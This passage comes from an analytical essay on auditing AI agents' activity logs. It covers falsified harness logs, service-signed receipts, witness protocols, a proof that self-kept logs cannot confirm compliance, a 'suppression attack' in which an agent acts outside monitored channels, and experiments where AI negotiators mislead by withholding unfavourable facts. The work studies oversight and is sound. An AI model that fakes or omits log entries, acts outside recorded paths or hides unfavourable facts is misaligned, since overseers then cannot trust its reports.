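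| The other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first test's figure of one false alarm is flattering and hard to trust alone, because the team widened an exemption after seeing the records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms arose because a harness logs the last tool output of a run but never sends it to the model. This is harmless, and it is the case the team later exempted more widely.

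The second test is stronger evidence because the team committed to every rule before any of the records existed. The program found omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were tool calls that really were missing from SWE-agent's records. To make sure the check for fabrications wasn't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered logs from the two tests with ledgers from different tasks, and the check flagged every log.

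In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules wrote 100 fabrications, and the original check missed 35 of them. A repaired version, finalized before the second round, caught all 50 fabrications in that round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, while the original check had flagged none of those.

A ledger of messages can contain false statements. In 11 runs, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed test had passed and wrote the same report in its log, so the ledger's messages matched the log. The ledger also keeps a separate record of processes, which showed that the test program had ended with a failure code. This record exposed the false report in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. It includes only the exit code, not the program's full output.

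The overhead is modest. The ledger needed about 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, although the team's version used 2.78 times as much because it stored duplicate copies. Passing model traffic through the logger typically added about a millisecond per call.

A bigger problem for the supplier is that the same person ran the harness and the ledger. The study assumed that this person was honest. If the manufacturer ran both, the supplier would have two accounts, both from the party it doesn't trust.

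The operator can't edit the model provider's stored copies, so they can be used to check the ledger. In the test with three harnesses, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. The researchers were retrieving records of their own calls from one provider, whereas a supplier would presumably need the manufacturer or the provider to cooperate.

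Dai and colleagues conclude: "What makes a record evidence is a second writer, not a better reader." Their results support this well for short coding tasks, where the relevant events happen on a computer that the second writer can observe. When a model pays an invoice, some of the relevant events happen elsewhere. The provider's copy could show that the model asked to pay invoice 152 on 11 May, but not when the seller received the money. To show that, the supplier needs a record written by the bank or the seller.

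### Receipts signed by the service

In Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes in *Notarized Agents*, the second writer is the service that the agent calls. Sello uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. If the manufacturer's agent asked its bank to pay an invoice, the process would go as follows.

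1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed file that allows it to use the bank's service. The token contains the manufacturer's public encryption key. The signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The bank checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The bank writes a receipt giving the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
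4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the manufacturer's key, then signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. The bank sends this to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that it has included the receipt.

To check the agent's activity, the manufacturer hashes the token and asks the log for receipts carrying that hash. It checks each inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt. Neither the agent nor a company that hosts it can forge a receipt without stealing a service's key.

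A thief who stole the bank's key could put any date on a receipt, so Sello goes by when the log added the receipt. Owners reject any receipt added after the bank revokes the key. Forgeries added between the theft and the revocation still pass.

An encrypted and signed receipt takes up 467 bytes, and the inclusion proof in Figuera's tests added 253. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processing, and checking one took 0.28. Checking receipts in bulk took about 0.32 milliseconds each, so an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the times exclude the time needed to reach a real log. The service could send the receipt without making the agent wait.

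A stranger cannot read the receipts, because they are encrypted to the agent's owner. Figuera suggests encrypting them to a regulator as well, but has not built this. The public can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. The registry of keys is a file signed by a single operator, and Figuera calls it a stopgap. A supplier relying on it would have to trust that operator not to list a sham bank.

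Figuera compares Sello with seven similar projects and finds that none includes a signature from the receiving service. This seems unfair to Signet, an open-source project for agents' tool servers. By Figuera's own account, Signet added a feature in which the server signs a receipt for its response with its own key. Signet still lacks the public log and the separate encryption key for the owner.

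### PeerReview, an earlier general design

The idea of having several parties keep signed accounts of the same events predates AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies it to networks of computers run by organisations that don't trust one another.

Every computer in PeerReview keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. When one computer sends a message, it includes a signed commitment to its log entry for that message. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgment with a similar commitment, so each computer has evidence of what the other should have logged. A computer can't invent a message from an honest computer because it lacks that computer's signature.

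In PeerReview, other computers act as witnesses. Each witness fetches the full log, feeds the recorded inputs into a trusted copy of the software, and checks that it produces the recorded outputs. If the outputs differ, the log and the signed commitments give evidence of the fault, which anyone can verify. Witnesses that co-sign a log's checkpoints do much less, since they never read the entries.

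PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects an honest computer, every honest computer will eventually have proof against a faulty one or will keep it under suspicion for failing to respond. It also guarantees that no honest computer will ever have proof against another honest one. PeerReview is certain to catch every such fault only if each faulty computer has at least one honest witness.

It takes surprisingly few witnesses to make this likely. Suppose a fraction φ of the computers are faulty and each computer has ψ witnesses chosen at random. The chance that all the witnesses of one computer are faulty is φ^ψ. Across N computers, the chance that at least one has only faulty witnesses is

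P = 1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N

In a system of 1,000 computers, a fifth of them faulty, assigning nine witnesses to each computer reduces P to about 0.05%. Eliminating the risk would take 200 witnesses per computer. The calculation assumes that witnesses are chosen at random, so a supplier can't rely on it when a customer has picked its own references.

The extra work can be substantial. In an email system, five witnesses per computer raised average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses apiece handled about a third as many requests, although they could postpone the checking during busy periods.

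AI agents don't fit this design well because replaying a log only works if the software gives the same output for the same input. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for tracing responsibility among several agents, extends PeerReview's protection against false accusations and records a random seed and a hash of the model. It takes these fields from an earlier system that logged random choices so that software making them could still be held accountable. Even with the seed, a supplier that can't run a proprietary model would have trouble replaying its output.

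The invoice claim can be checked without replaying the model to see whether it would make the same decision again, because the supplier only wants to know when the money arrived. Haeberlen and colleagues note that some applications could keep the signed logs and replace the replay with another check. Here, comparing the manufacturer's entries with the bank's and the seller's would be enough.

### Whether independence makes a record accurate

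The argument for relying on an independent writer has three premises: the writer saw the event, reports it honestly, and does not collude with anyone who benefits from a false entry. If all three hold, the record should be accurate, apart from honest mistakes.

The writer of a record often sees less of the event than the claim requires. A payment service might sign a receipt marked "success" because it accepted the instruction, even though the transfer failed the next day. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log could be flawless, so exposing the error would take readings from nearby stations or a satellite image. The remedy is to choose a writer who can observe what the claim describes. The supplier wants to know whether money reached sellers on time, and the sellers' banks can observe that better than the manufacturer's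 payment software can. For some claims, such as that an agent negotiated in good faith, there may be no writer who saw everything relevant.

Honesty is harder to check. A seller in a dispute with the manufacturer might report a punctual payment as late, while one hoping for more orders might report a late payment as punctual. A signature doesn't prevent either false report, but it makes the report hard to change later. With only one account of the payment, the supplier has nothing to compare it with, but if the seller signs a receipt dated 8 May and the bank's statement gives 29 May, the supplier at least knows that something is wrong.

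Collusion is the most serious problem because it can remove that comparison too. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest and admits that Sello can't detect a falsehood that all the services agree on. As a defence, Figuera proposes looking for receipts from every service that a real action would have involved. A genuine payment might leave traces at the bank, the seller and the seller's bank, so faking one would require help from all three. Figuera describes this as an extra layer of defence, not a cryptographic guarantee.

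Checking receipts works best for actions that several unrelated parties see, and only if the supplier knows which receipts to expect. Many tool calls involve only one service, and when they involve several, those services may have the same owner. Even an accurate receipt can mislead if the seller belongs to the manufacturer, because paying a subsidiary on time is weak evidence of how the manufacturer treats other creditors.

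So independence can't guarantee accuracy, but it still helps the supplier, who no longer has to take the word of a customer asking for credit. In most cases a bank probably wouldn't risk its reputation over one invoice, though a small seller that depends on the manufacturer's orders might. The supplier can therefore trust a receipt about as much as it has reason to trust the signer, and several receipts are stronger evidence than one only if their signers are unlikely to be working together.

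### Why a service would sign

Services have little reason to issue these receipts. Figuera put adoption of Sello at zero in May 2026, with no legal requirement, commercial pressure or customer demand for it. The half-millisecond of processing is unlikely to deter a bank, but it would also have to protect a signing key, connect to a log and handle complaints about incorrect receipts, mainly for the benefit of its customers' future trading partners.

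Figuera suggests three ways this could change. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could reject transactions without them, or services that issue them could charge more. The EU AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems, but it doesn't require outside services to sign anything, so regulators would have to specify a receipt format. Services can charge more only if customers value receipts, and few do while hardly any receipts exist.

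Making settlement depend on receipts looks more promising because a service that refused would lose business immediately. PeerReview used a similar incentive. In one experiment, 100 computers were supposed to pass a video stream along to one another. When one refused to forward anything, its witnesses exposed it and the others stopped sending it the stream. But every computer in that network already ran PeerReview. A payment system would first need enough services to join that it gained more than it lost by excluding the rest.

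The manufacturer could also pay its sellers to sign, since it wants the credit. That would solve the incentive problem but make the sellers less independent, because they would be earning money from the customer whose punctuality they were vouching for. A flat fee for every receipt, whether the payment was early or late, would be less of a concern than a fee only for favourable ones, so the supplier would want to know which kind the manufacturer paid.

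## Completeness and missing events

Even if the bank and the sellers confirmed all 200 entries in the manufacturer's log, the supplier wouldn't know whether there should have been 240. If nobody entered a late payment, the log has no false entry to catch and its hash chain is still intact.

"The agent always paid on time" is a claim about every invoice in scope, so one late payment refutes it. To confirm it, the supplier needs all of the invoices and a reason to believe that there are no others. A long record of on-time payments doesn't provide that reason, because it could still omit a late one.

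Refuting the claim also requires some complete records. Invoice 152 was due on 12 May. Suppose the bank's statement shows that the seller received money on 29 May. The agent might still have paid on time if that was a duplicate payment. To rule this out, the supplier needs a full statement of the seller's account from the invoice date to 12 May. Confirming the claim would require full records from every seller for six months.

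### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao turns this difference into rules for auditors. A claim must fix its policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance, so an auditor can reject "Our agent is safe" without examining any records. This requirement comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which an accountant checks, before accepting an engagement, that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

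As with the invoice claim, one authenticated violation contradicts a claim, while supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action met the policy. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, contradicting the claim also requires that the record where the approval should appear is complete for the relevant period.

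Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality, which let a financial auditor check only some transactions and tolerate small errors. Sampling would save the supplier work, but it wouldn't solve the problem of missing events, because an auditor has to draw the sample from a full list.

### The same-records lemma

Zhao proves that some evidence can never justify a verdict of supported. The proof uses a simplified model with four assumptions:

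- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one it didn't take.
- An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
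- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. R(w) denotes the records an auditor reads in world w, and f is the rule that turns records into a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Lemma: if R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both.

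The rule's only input is the records, which are the same in w₁ and w₂, so f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂)). "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves "undecidable".

In the purchasing example, w₁ could be a history in which the agent pays 200 invoices on time and all 200 payments are logged. In w₂, the agent also pays a 201st invoice forty days late, and the harness doesn't log that payment. A supplier who has only the log sees the same file in both cases.

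The first corollary generalises this. Suppose that, in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported", however many good entries the log contains. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If it is true, the agent could have committed a violation that the audited party left out of its log. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so the lemma applies.

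A second corollary applies to policies that require a person to approve each action and its details. If the independent records don't show such approval for some action, a sound rule can't return "supported", because the same records would fit a world in which nobody approved that action.

The third applies the result to tamper-evident logs. Under the same condition as the first, signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints can't justify "supported" if they cover only entries that the audited party submits. In the earlier example, the insurer's checkpoint, e5f2, was the digest of a log with four invoices. If the agent had paid a fifth invoice late in May and the harness had never logged it, the digest would have been the same. The hash chain that verified in all 28 of Dai and colleagues' falsified runs had the same weakness.

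It is easier to disprove a claim of compliance than to prove it. Suppose a policy requires an approval for each action, the records show an action subject to that policy, and a complete approval log contains no approval covering it. The claim is then false, because every history consistent with these records includes the action without an approval.

The lemma sets a high standard because a sound rule must never be wrong. A supplier deciding on one order can settle for a good probability, and an undecidable claim can still be likely. If one of 201 payments was late and the harness dropped one entry at random, the chance that it dropped the late one is 1 in 201. If 40 of 240 payments were late and the harness dropped 40 entries at random, the chance that the log shows no late payments is practically zero. So 200 on-time entries are strong evidence of punctual payment if losses are unrelated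 to lateness.

But that is a big assumption, even if no one is dishonest. Most of the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs in the earlier tests were calls it had rejected, so the missing calls were largely the agent's mistakes. The supplier would also have to consider that someone might have left out late payments on purpose.

### An email case with a missing entry

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. Zhao invented this case for teaching and ran no agent, so the case doesn't measure how often such gaps occur.

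The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. Under version 3 of policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends anything. One approval may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The auditor again has the agent's log, the permissions server's log of approvals, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

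| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Settings only: the agent may email any address, and an approval step is configured | March claim undecidable |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree | This email met the policy |
| Email tx-23: a confirmation click in the agent's log, a delivery in the gateway's log, no approval in the server's complete log | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31: no approval named in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is missing | Undecidable for this email |
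| An extra email: a delivery in the gateway's log, no entry in the agent's log, no approval | Undecidable for this email |

The agent's settings can't prove or disprove the claim because they show only what the agent could do. For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and a matching hash. These records show that one email was approved before delivery, but verifying the claim would require the same match for every delivery in March.

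The verdict on tx-23 depends on the server's log being complete. The log is incomplete for tx-31 because the firm lost that hour of it in a storage migration. An approval may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao has the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, which seems right, because otherwise a firm could lose files and have its violations reported only as uncertain.

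A signed log can verify and still be missing an event. The agent's hash-chained, signed log passes every check, but it contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No outsider holds a checkpoint to compare against the log, so someone may also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain.

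The server has no approval for the fourth email either. This suggests a breach of P-7 but doesn't prove one, because P-7 governs only what the agent sends and the gateway's log doesn't show who sent the email. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program submitted each message. Until it does, a stranger should probably treat the mismatch as a warning about the whole log, even though it doesn't contradict anything.

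### If the model's assumptions fail

The impossibility results still hold in most cases where an assumption fails, because dropping an assumption adds possible histories without removing the pairs that ruled out "supported". The verdicts that an auditor does reach depend more on the assumptions.

In the email case, the gateway shows that tx-23 left a shared account, but only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent it. If the harness can invent actions, as the altered version of aider invented a test report, that log entry could be false, and one piece of the evidence for "contradicted" would be unreliable.

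The assumption about signed-in accounts could fail if an agent works in a person's browser and clicks "approve" itself. The server would then log an approval that no person gave, and an auditor would pass an email that violated the policy.

The gateway is no longer independent if its staff edit its log for their colleagues or if a rogue agent gets into it. If there is no other independent record, the first corollary rules out "supported".

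Completeness is the hardest of the model's assumptions to check. An auditor can test the agent's log against the gateway's log, but then needs some reason to think the gateway's log has no gaps. Testing that log against another record raises the same question about the new record. In practice, the auditor has to stop at a system whose design makes omissions unlikely, such as a mail server that logs each message before releasing it.

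Zhao hasn't tested the method. The suggested test is to plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records, re-sign a trimmed log, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Events that nobody recorded

An event can be missing because the harness never recorded it. The usual remedy is to route important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own log. An auditor then checks this log and the harness's log against each other, which can expose both invented and omitted entries.

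The comparison needs an identifier that appears in both logs, which tx-31 lacked. It also needs the details that determine an action's effect. *AIMS*, a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity, requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, however, its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore record an agent's payment request without the payee or amount and still comply.

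Zhao suggests that, besides keeping records, a gateway should check for an approval before delivering anything, so an unapproved email would never leave. The firm would then rely on the gateway to enforce the policy correctly, which an auditor can test by trying to send a few unapproved emails.

For the invoice claim, the bank can act as the gateway. It sees every payment from the manufacturer's account, so its statements would reveal a payment missing from the log, but not an invoice that the agent never paid. Only the seller that sent the invoice would have an independent record of it, and the supplier can ask only the sellers it knows about. An invoicing platform that all of the manufacturer's sellers had to use could close this gap, but only if it were willing to answer the supplier.

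### Entries that a log doesn't return

Sometimes a record exists but the person asking for it doesn't receive it. Sello, the receipt system described earlier, has this problem even though outside services write the receipts. Figuera points out that when an owner searches a log for a token's hash, the log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check.

The log's operator may be withholding the other ten, or the log may have no search index for that field. Rekor, the public log that Sello's first version uses, doesn't index arbitrary fields like this one. The owner may also have searched one log when some of the receipts were in another.

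Figuera describes three remedies but doesn't build any of them. One is for the log to sign a statement that its answer contains every match up to a certain log size. The answer could still be false, but if the bank later produced a missing receipt and proof that the log held it at that size, the signed statement would be evidence against the log's operator. If nobody kept a copy of the missing receipt, the false answer could go unnoticed.

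An owner who downloads the whole log doesn't have to trust its search results. The token's hash isn't encrypted, so the owner can scan for it and then decrypt the matches. Figuera calls this expensive, and the work grows as others add receipts to the log. A supplier would need to know every token the agent had used just to find the agent's encrypted entries.

Services could also send each receipt to several independent logs. A dishonest operator could then hide a receipt only if the operators of all the other logs that held it cooperated. This is probably the most practical of the three options for an owner, although it means more work for the services.

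None of these methods recovers a receipt that never reached a log. If the bank's software crashes before submitting one, a search of even an accurate log will return no match.

### Activity outside every observed channel

An agent can also act where no independent writer records what it does. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation. If an agent calls no participating service, the owner finds an empty log, which looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. Zhao likewise says it is impossible to prove that no action bypassed every recorded path.

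Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services send signed "heartbeats" every few seconds, whether or not the agent has called them. A missing heartbeat would be evidence that someone was blocking reports. The operator could also block the heartbeats, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner. But heartbeats cover only the services on the list. If the manufacturer's agent paid a seller from an account at another bank, the first bank's heartbeats would arrive as usual.

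Another approach is to monitor the machine running the agent instead of the services it calls. *Right to History*, the proposal for recording agents on their owner's hardware, would log every action at the operating-system level, according to Figuera. That could capture calls to services that issue no receipts. But it requires control of the machine, which the owner of a hosted agent doesn't have. It also means a stranger must again rely on a record controlled by the party making the claim.

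The manufacturer could instead narrow its claim to a channel that someone else monitors completely: "Every payment the agent made from this account between January and June arrived by the due date in the payment order." The bank could support that claim without help from any seller, as long as it could tell the agent's payments from other people's. The supplier would have to decide whether this account is representative of the rest, which is easier if it knows that nearly all of the manufacturer's purchases go through the account.

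### Whether legal logging duties are enough

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring in use. It doesn't mention tamper evidence, an independent log writer or a test for missing entries, so its text doesn't support relying on compliance as proof that a log is complete.

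Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. Even this list doesn't require the input data from searches that found no match.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Article 12 duty to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One stated reason was that technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that entered service in 2026 might therefore never fall under Article 12, even if its use is high-risk.

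Compliance wouldn't give the supplier access either. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office appoint outside auditors and order operators to provide access to the systems it supervises, but the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. It must publish decisions that find a breach, so the supplier might learn of a serious failure. Figuera notes that the Act also requires deployers to keep logs for six months. If a firm kept them no longer than that, January's entries could be gone by the time a supplier asked in September.

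Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers logging capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model. According to Zhao's references, it has been at stage 50.20, part of the final-draft phase, since 28 August 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links it and a European counterpart, CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18229-1*, to Article 12. The European standard is listed for publication on 30 May 2027 and was "under approval" in late September. Zhao could not read either draft, so the finding that current guidance leaves claims unsettled doesn't cover them. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a record-keeping guide that is not legally binding.

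In the United States, the relevant NIST drafts are voluntary and mostly deal with other matters. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work, because documentation practices for them are less mature. It therefore has no defined place to describe an approval step or a payment gateway. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST says the next revision may be final. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) is about evaluation, and its initial draft was open for comment until 6 October. The security controls NIST is preparing for single agents and groups of agents focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

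Zhao proposes that future guidance require operators to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and regularly compare its log with the agent's. The second writer would keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and retention. This would help an auditor more than Article 12 does, but the supplier would still need someone to show it the result. For an unpaid invoice, the second writer would also have to be someone other than the bank.

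## Selective disclosure and silence

Even if the sellers' receipts confirm every payment on the manufacturer's list, the manufacturer chose which payments to include. Showing part of a record and withholding the rest is called selective disclosure. Late payments may be on record somewhere, but the supplier doesn't see them and has to decide what their absence from the list means.

AI agents may be prone to selective disclosure. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other, and sometimes only one side had private information. The better-informed agents rarely lied outright, but they consistently misled the other side or held back facts that would have helped it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers posed as a different type of buyer at most 4.0% of the time on average, but they revealed their true type only about half the time.

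### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can reveal almost everything a party is withholding. Suppose five agents pay 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of their invoices on time. Each can prove its rate or stay silent, and a supplier offers better terms to agents it thinks have higher rates. The supplier assumes that a silent agent's rate is the average for all the agents still silent.

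| Round | Agents still silent | Supplier's estimate for a silent agent | Agents that now disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 80 | 100 and 90 |
| 2 | 80, 70, 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 70, 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | None |

The best agents disclose their rates because the supplier would otherwise assume they were only average. Once they disclose, the average among the silent agents falls, so the next-best agent has a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. The supplier then knows its rate too. Economists call this unraveling. The rounds only illustrate the reasoning, and agents that could think it through would all disclose at once.

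The argument depends on five premises:

1. An agent can stay silent about its rate but can't lie about it.
2. Disclosure costs nothing.
3. The supplier knows that the agent has a record it could show.
4. Every agent gains from a higher estimate of its rate.
5. The supplier draws the right inference from silence.

Signed receipts from independent sellers go some way towards the first premise. The others are harder to meet.

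### When good agents stay silent too

Suppose disclosure costs an agent the equivalent of eight points in the supplier's estimate. For the manufacturer, this cost might be a fee to its sellers for receipts, or the damage from revealing its prices. The agents at 100, 90 and 80 still disclose, in the same rounds as before. But the agent at 70 would end up with the equivalent of 62 if it disclosed and 65 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent, as does the agent at 60. The supplier can no longer tell these two agents apart.

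Disclosure can also hurt a good seller. *Strategic information disclosure* (2011) models competing firms whose products differ in several ways and whose customers want different things. More information can make customers more sensitive to price, which lowers prices and profits. A firm with a high-quality product may then withhold information even if disclosure is free, contrary to the fourth premise.

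In 1985, Ronald Dye considered what happens if the supplier doesn't know whether a record exists. Take ten agents, two at each rate, and suppose that only one of each pair kept a usable record. The agents with records at 100, 90 and 80 disclose. Seven agents are then silent: the five with nothing to show and the two with records at 70 and 60. Their average rate is

(100 + 90 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 70 + 60) / 7 ≈ 75.7

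The agent with a record at 70 would only lower the supplier's estimate by disclosing it, so it can stay silent and pass as an agent with no record.

Most agents can probably hide this way now, because the frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keep no record that an outsider could check. Silence would be more suspicious if such records were common.

The supplier may also know that a record exists but not how long it is. If it sees 200 punctual payments and knows that 240 invoices fell due, it can assume the other 40 were late, which gives an on-time rate of 83%. Without knowing the total, it has no reason to rate the manufacturer lower.

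### How people read silence

Whether the last premise holds depends partly on psychology. Jin, Luca and Martin tested it with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent, and a second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second earned more for accurate ones. According to the unraveling argument, the first player should report every number above 1, and the second should guess 1 when the first is silent.

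In practice, the first players reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many of the second players guessed that the withheld numbers were more favourable than they were, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the first players correctly expected this leniency, and their expectations strongly predicted how much they withheld.

The same mistake would be costly for the supplier. If it always assumed that a silent agent paid 80% of invoices on time, agents that paid 70% or 60% on time would never disclose, and the supplier would overestimate them by 15 points on average. A supplier also gets feedback slowly, because it only learns whether a customer pays once the invoice falls due.

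Some buyers did treat silence as bad news in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), an experiment with two competing sellers. When sellers of riskier products could disclose a certificate but neither did, buyers purchased less than in a version without certificates. With better products, over 90% of buyers purchased either way. Skepticism also depends on what people want to believe. Hagenbach and Saucet found in *Motivated Skepticism* that people were less skeptical of silence when the skeptical conclusion reflected badly on themselves.

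### How AI models read silence

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) reports the closest test with AI models as readers. In its game, MixTalk, one model knows the details of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and writes a message about them. It can leave details out, and it receives a small penalty for each one it states. Another model may check a few of the claims before estimating every detail, including those left out. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing.

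The team measured how far readers marked down the omitted details. A score of zero means a reader estimated those details at their usual average, as if silence carried no information. With 12 details, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10, so they were slightly suspicious. With 24 details, three of the models scored between −0.02 and 0.00, so they hardly reacted to silence, although the senders had left out at least half of the details by importance.

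This isn't clear evidence of a mistake, because the sender lost something with each statement and so sometimes had an innocent reason to stay silent. Newer models may also do better than these five, which included GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.1-Fast. But another of the team's tests matters more to the supplier. The team reran the game between one pair of models and gave the reader the true value of every detail the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped fabricating and began leaving out unfavourable details instead. Better checks on individual records could similarly lead agents to rely more on selective disclosure.

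A reader also has to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text removed from a document. They did poorly, especially when little was missing, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check medical notes. When a panel reviewed possible errors, it confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions, possibly because a judge can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission.

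A checklist helps because a missing item shows up as an empty line. A supplier that uses a model to review payment histories would do better to give it the number of invoices and the dates covered than to ask whether anything seems missing.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows how much selection can matter even when every published result is genuine. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

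Part of a high score is luck, so picking the highest of several scores also picks good luck. If N variants have the same distribution of measured scores s₁, …, s_N, and those scores vary independently, then for N ≥ 2,

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

where E means the average over many repetitions. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model without telling the site that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which makes both models and competes on the leaderboard.

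The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test variants privately under a policy public since March 2024, that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, and that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. The scores were within that margin, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that error. If the margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals with normally distributed errors, the higher score of two identical copies would average about 6 points too high, and the highest of ten about 16 points.

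LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulations showed a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Both results can't hold for the same spread of scores, because testing more variants gives a larger gain. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the part of a score that came from luck, as long as people are still voting on the same model.

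Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. They also added the public version to the leaderboard.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025 for the scores of models tested anonymously. The label stays until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also requires companies that give the public early access to a model to confirm in writing that they will release the same model.

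But Arena still allows private tests and shares the results only with the company concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but it has done neither. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run over 300 pre-release tests and over 400 evaluations of public models. Arena also now promises to share less of its data. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, while the 2026 policy promises only a fraction of the data.

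The changes deal with lucky scores fairly well, but they don't show how many attempts came before the published one. This now matters for agents too, because in October 2026 Arena launched an index that ranks models on problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims of completion.

### Registering runs in advance

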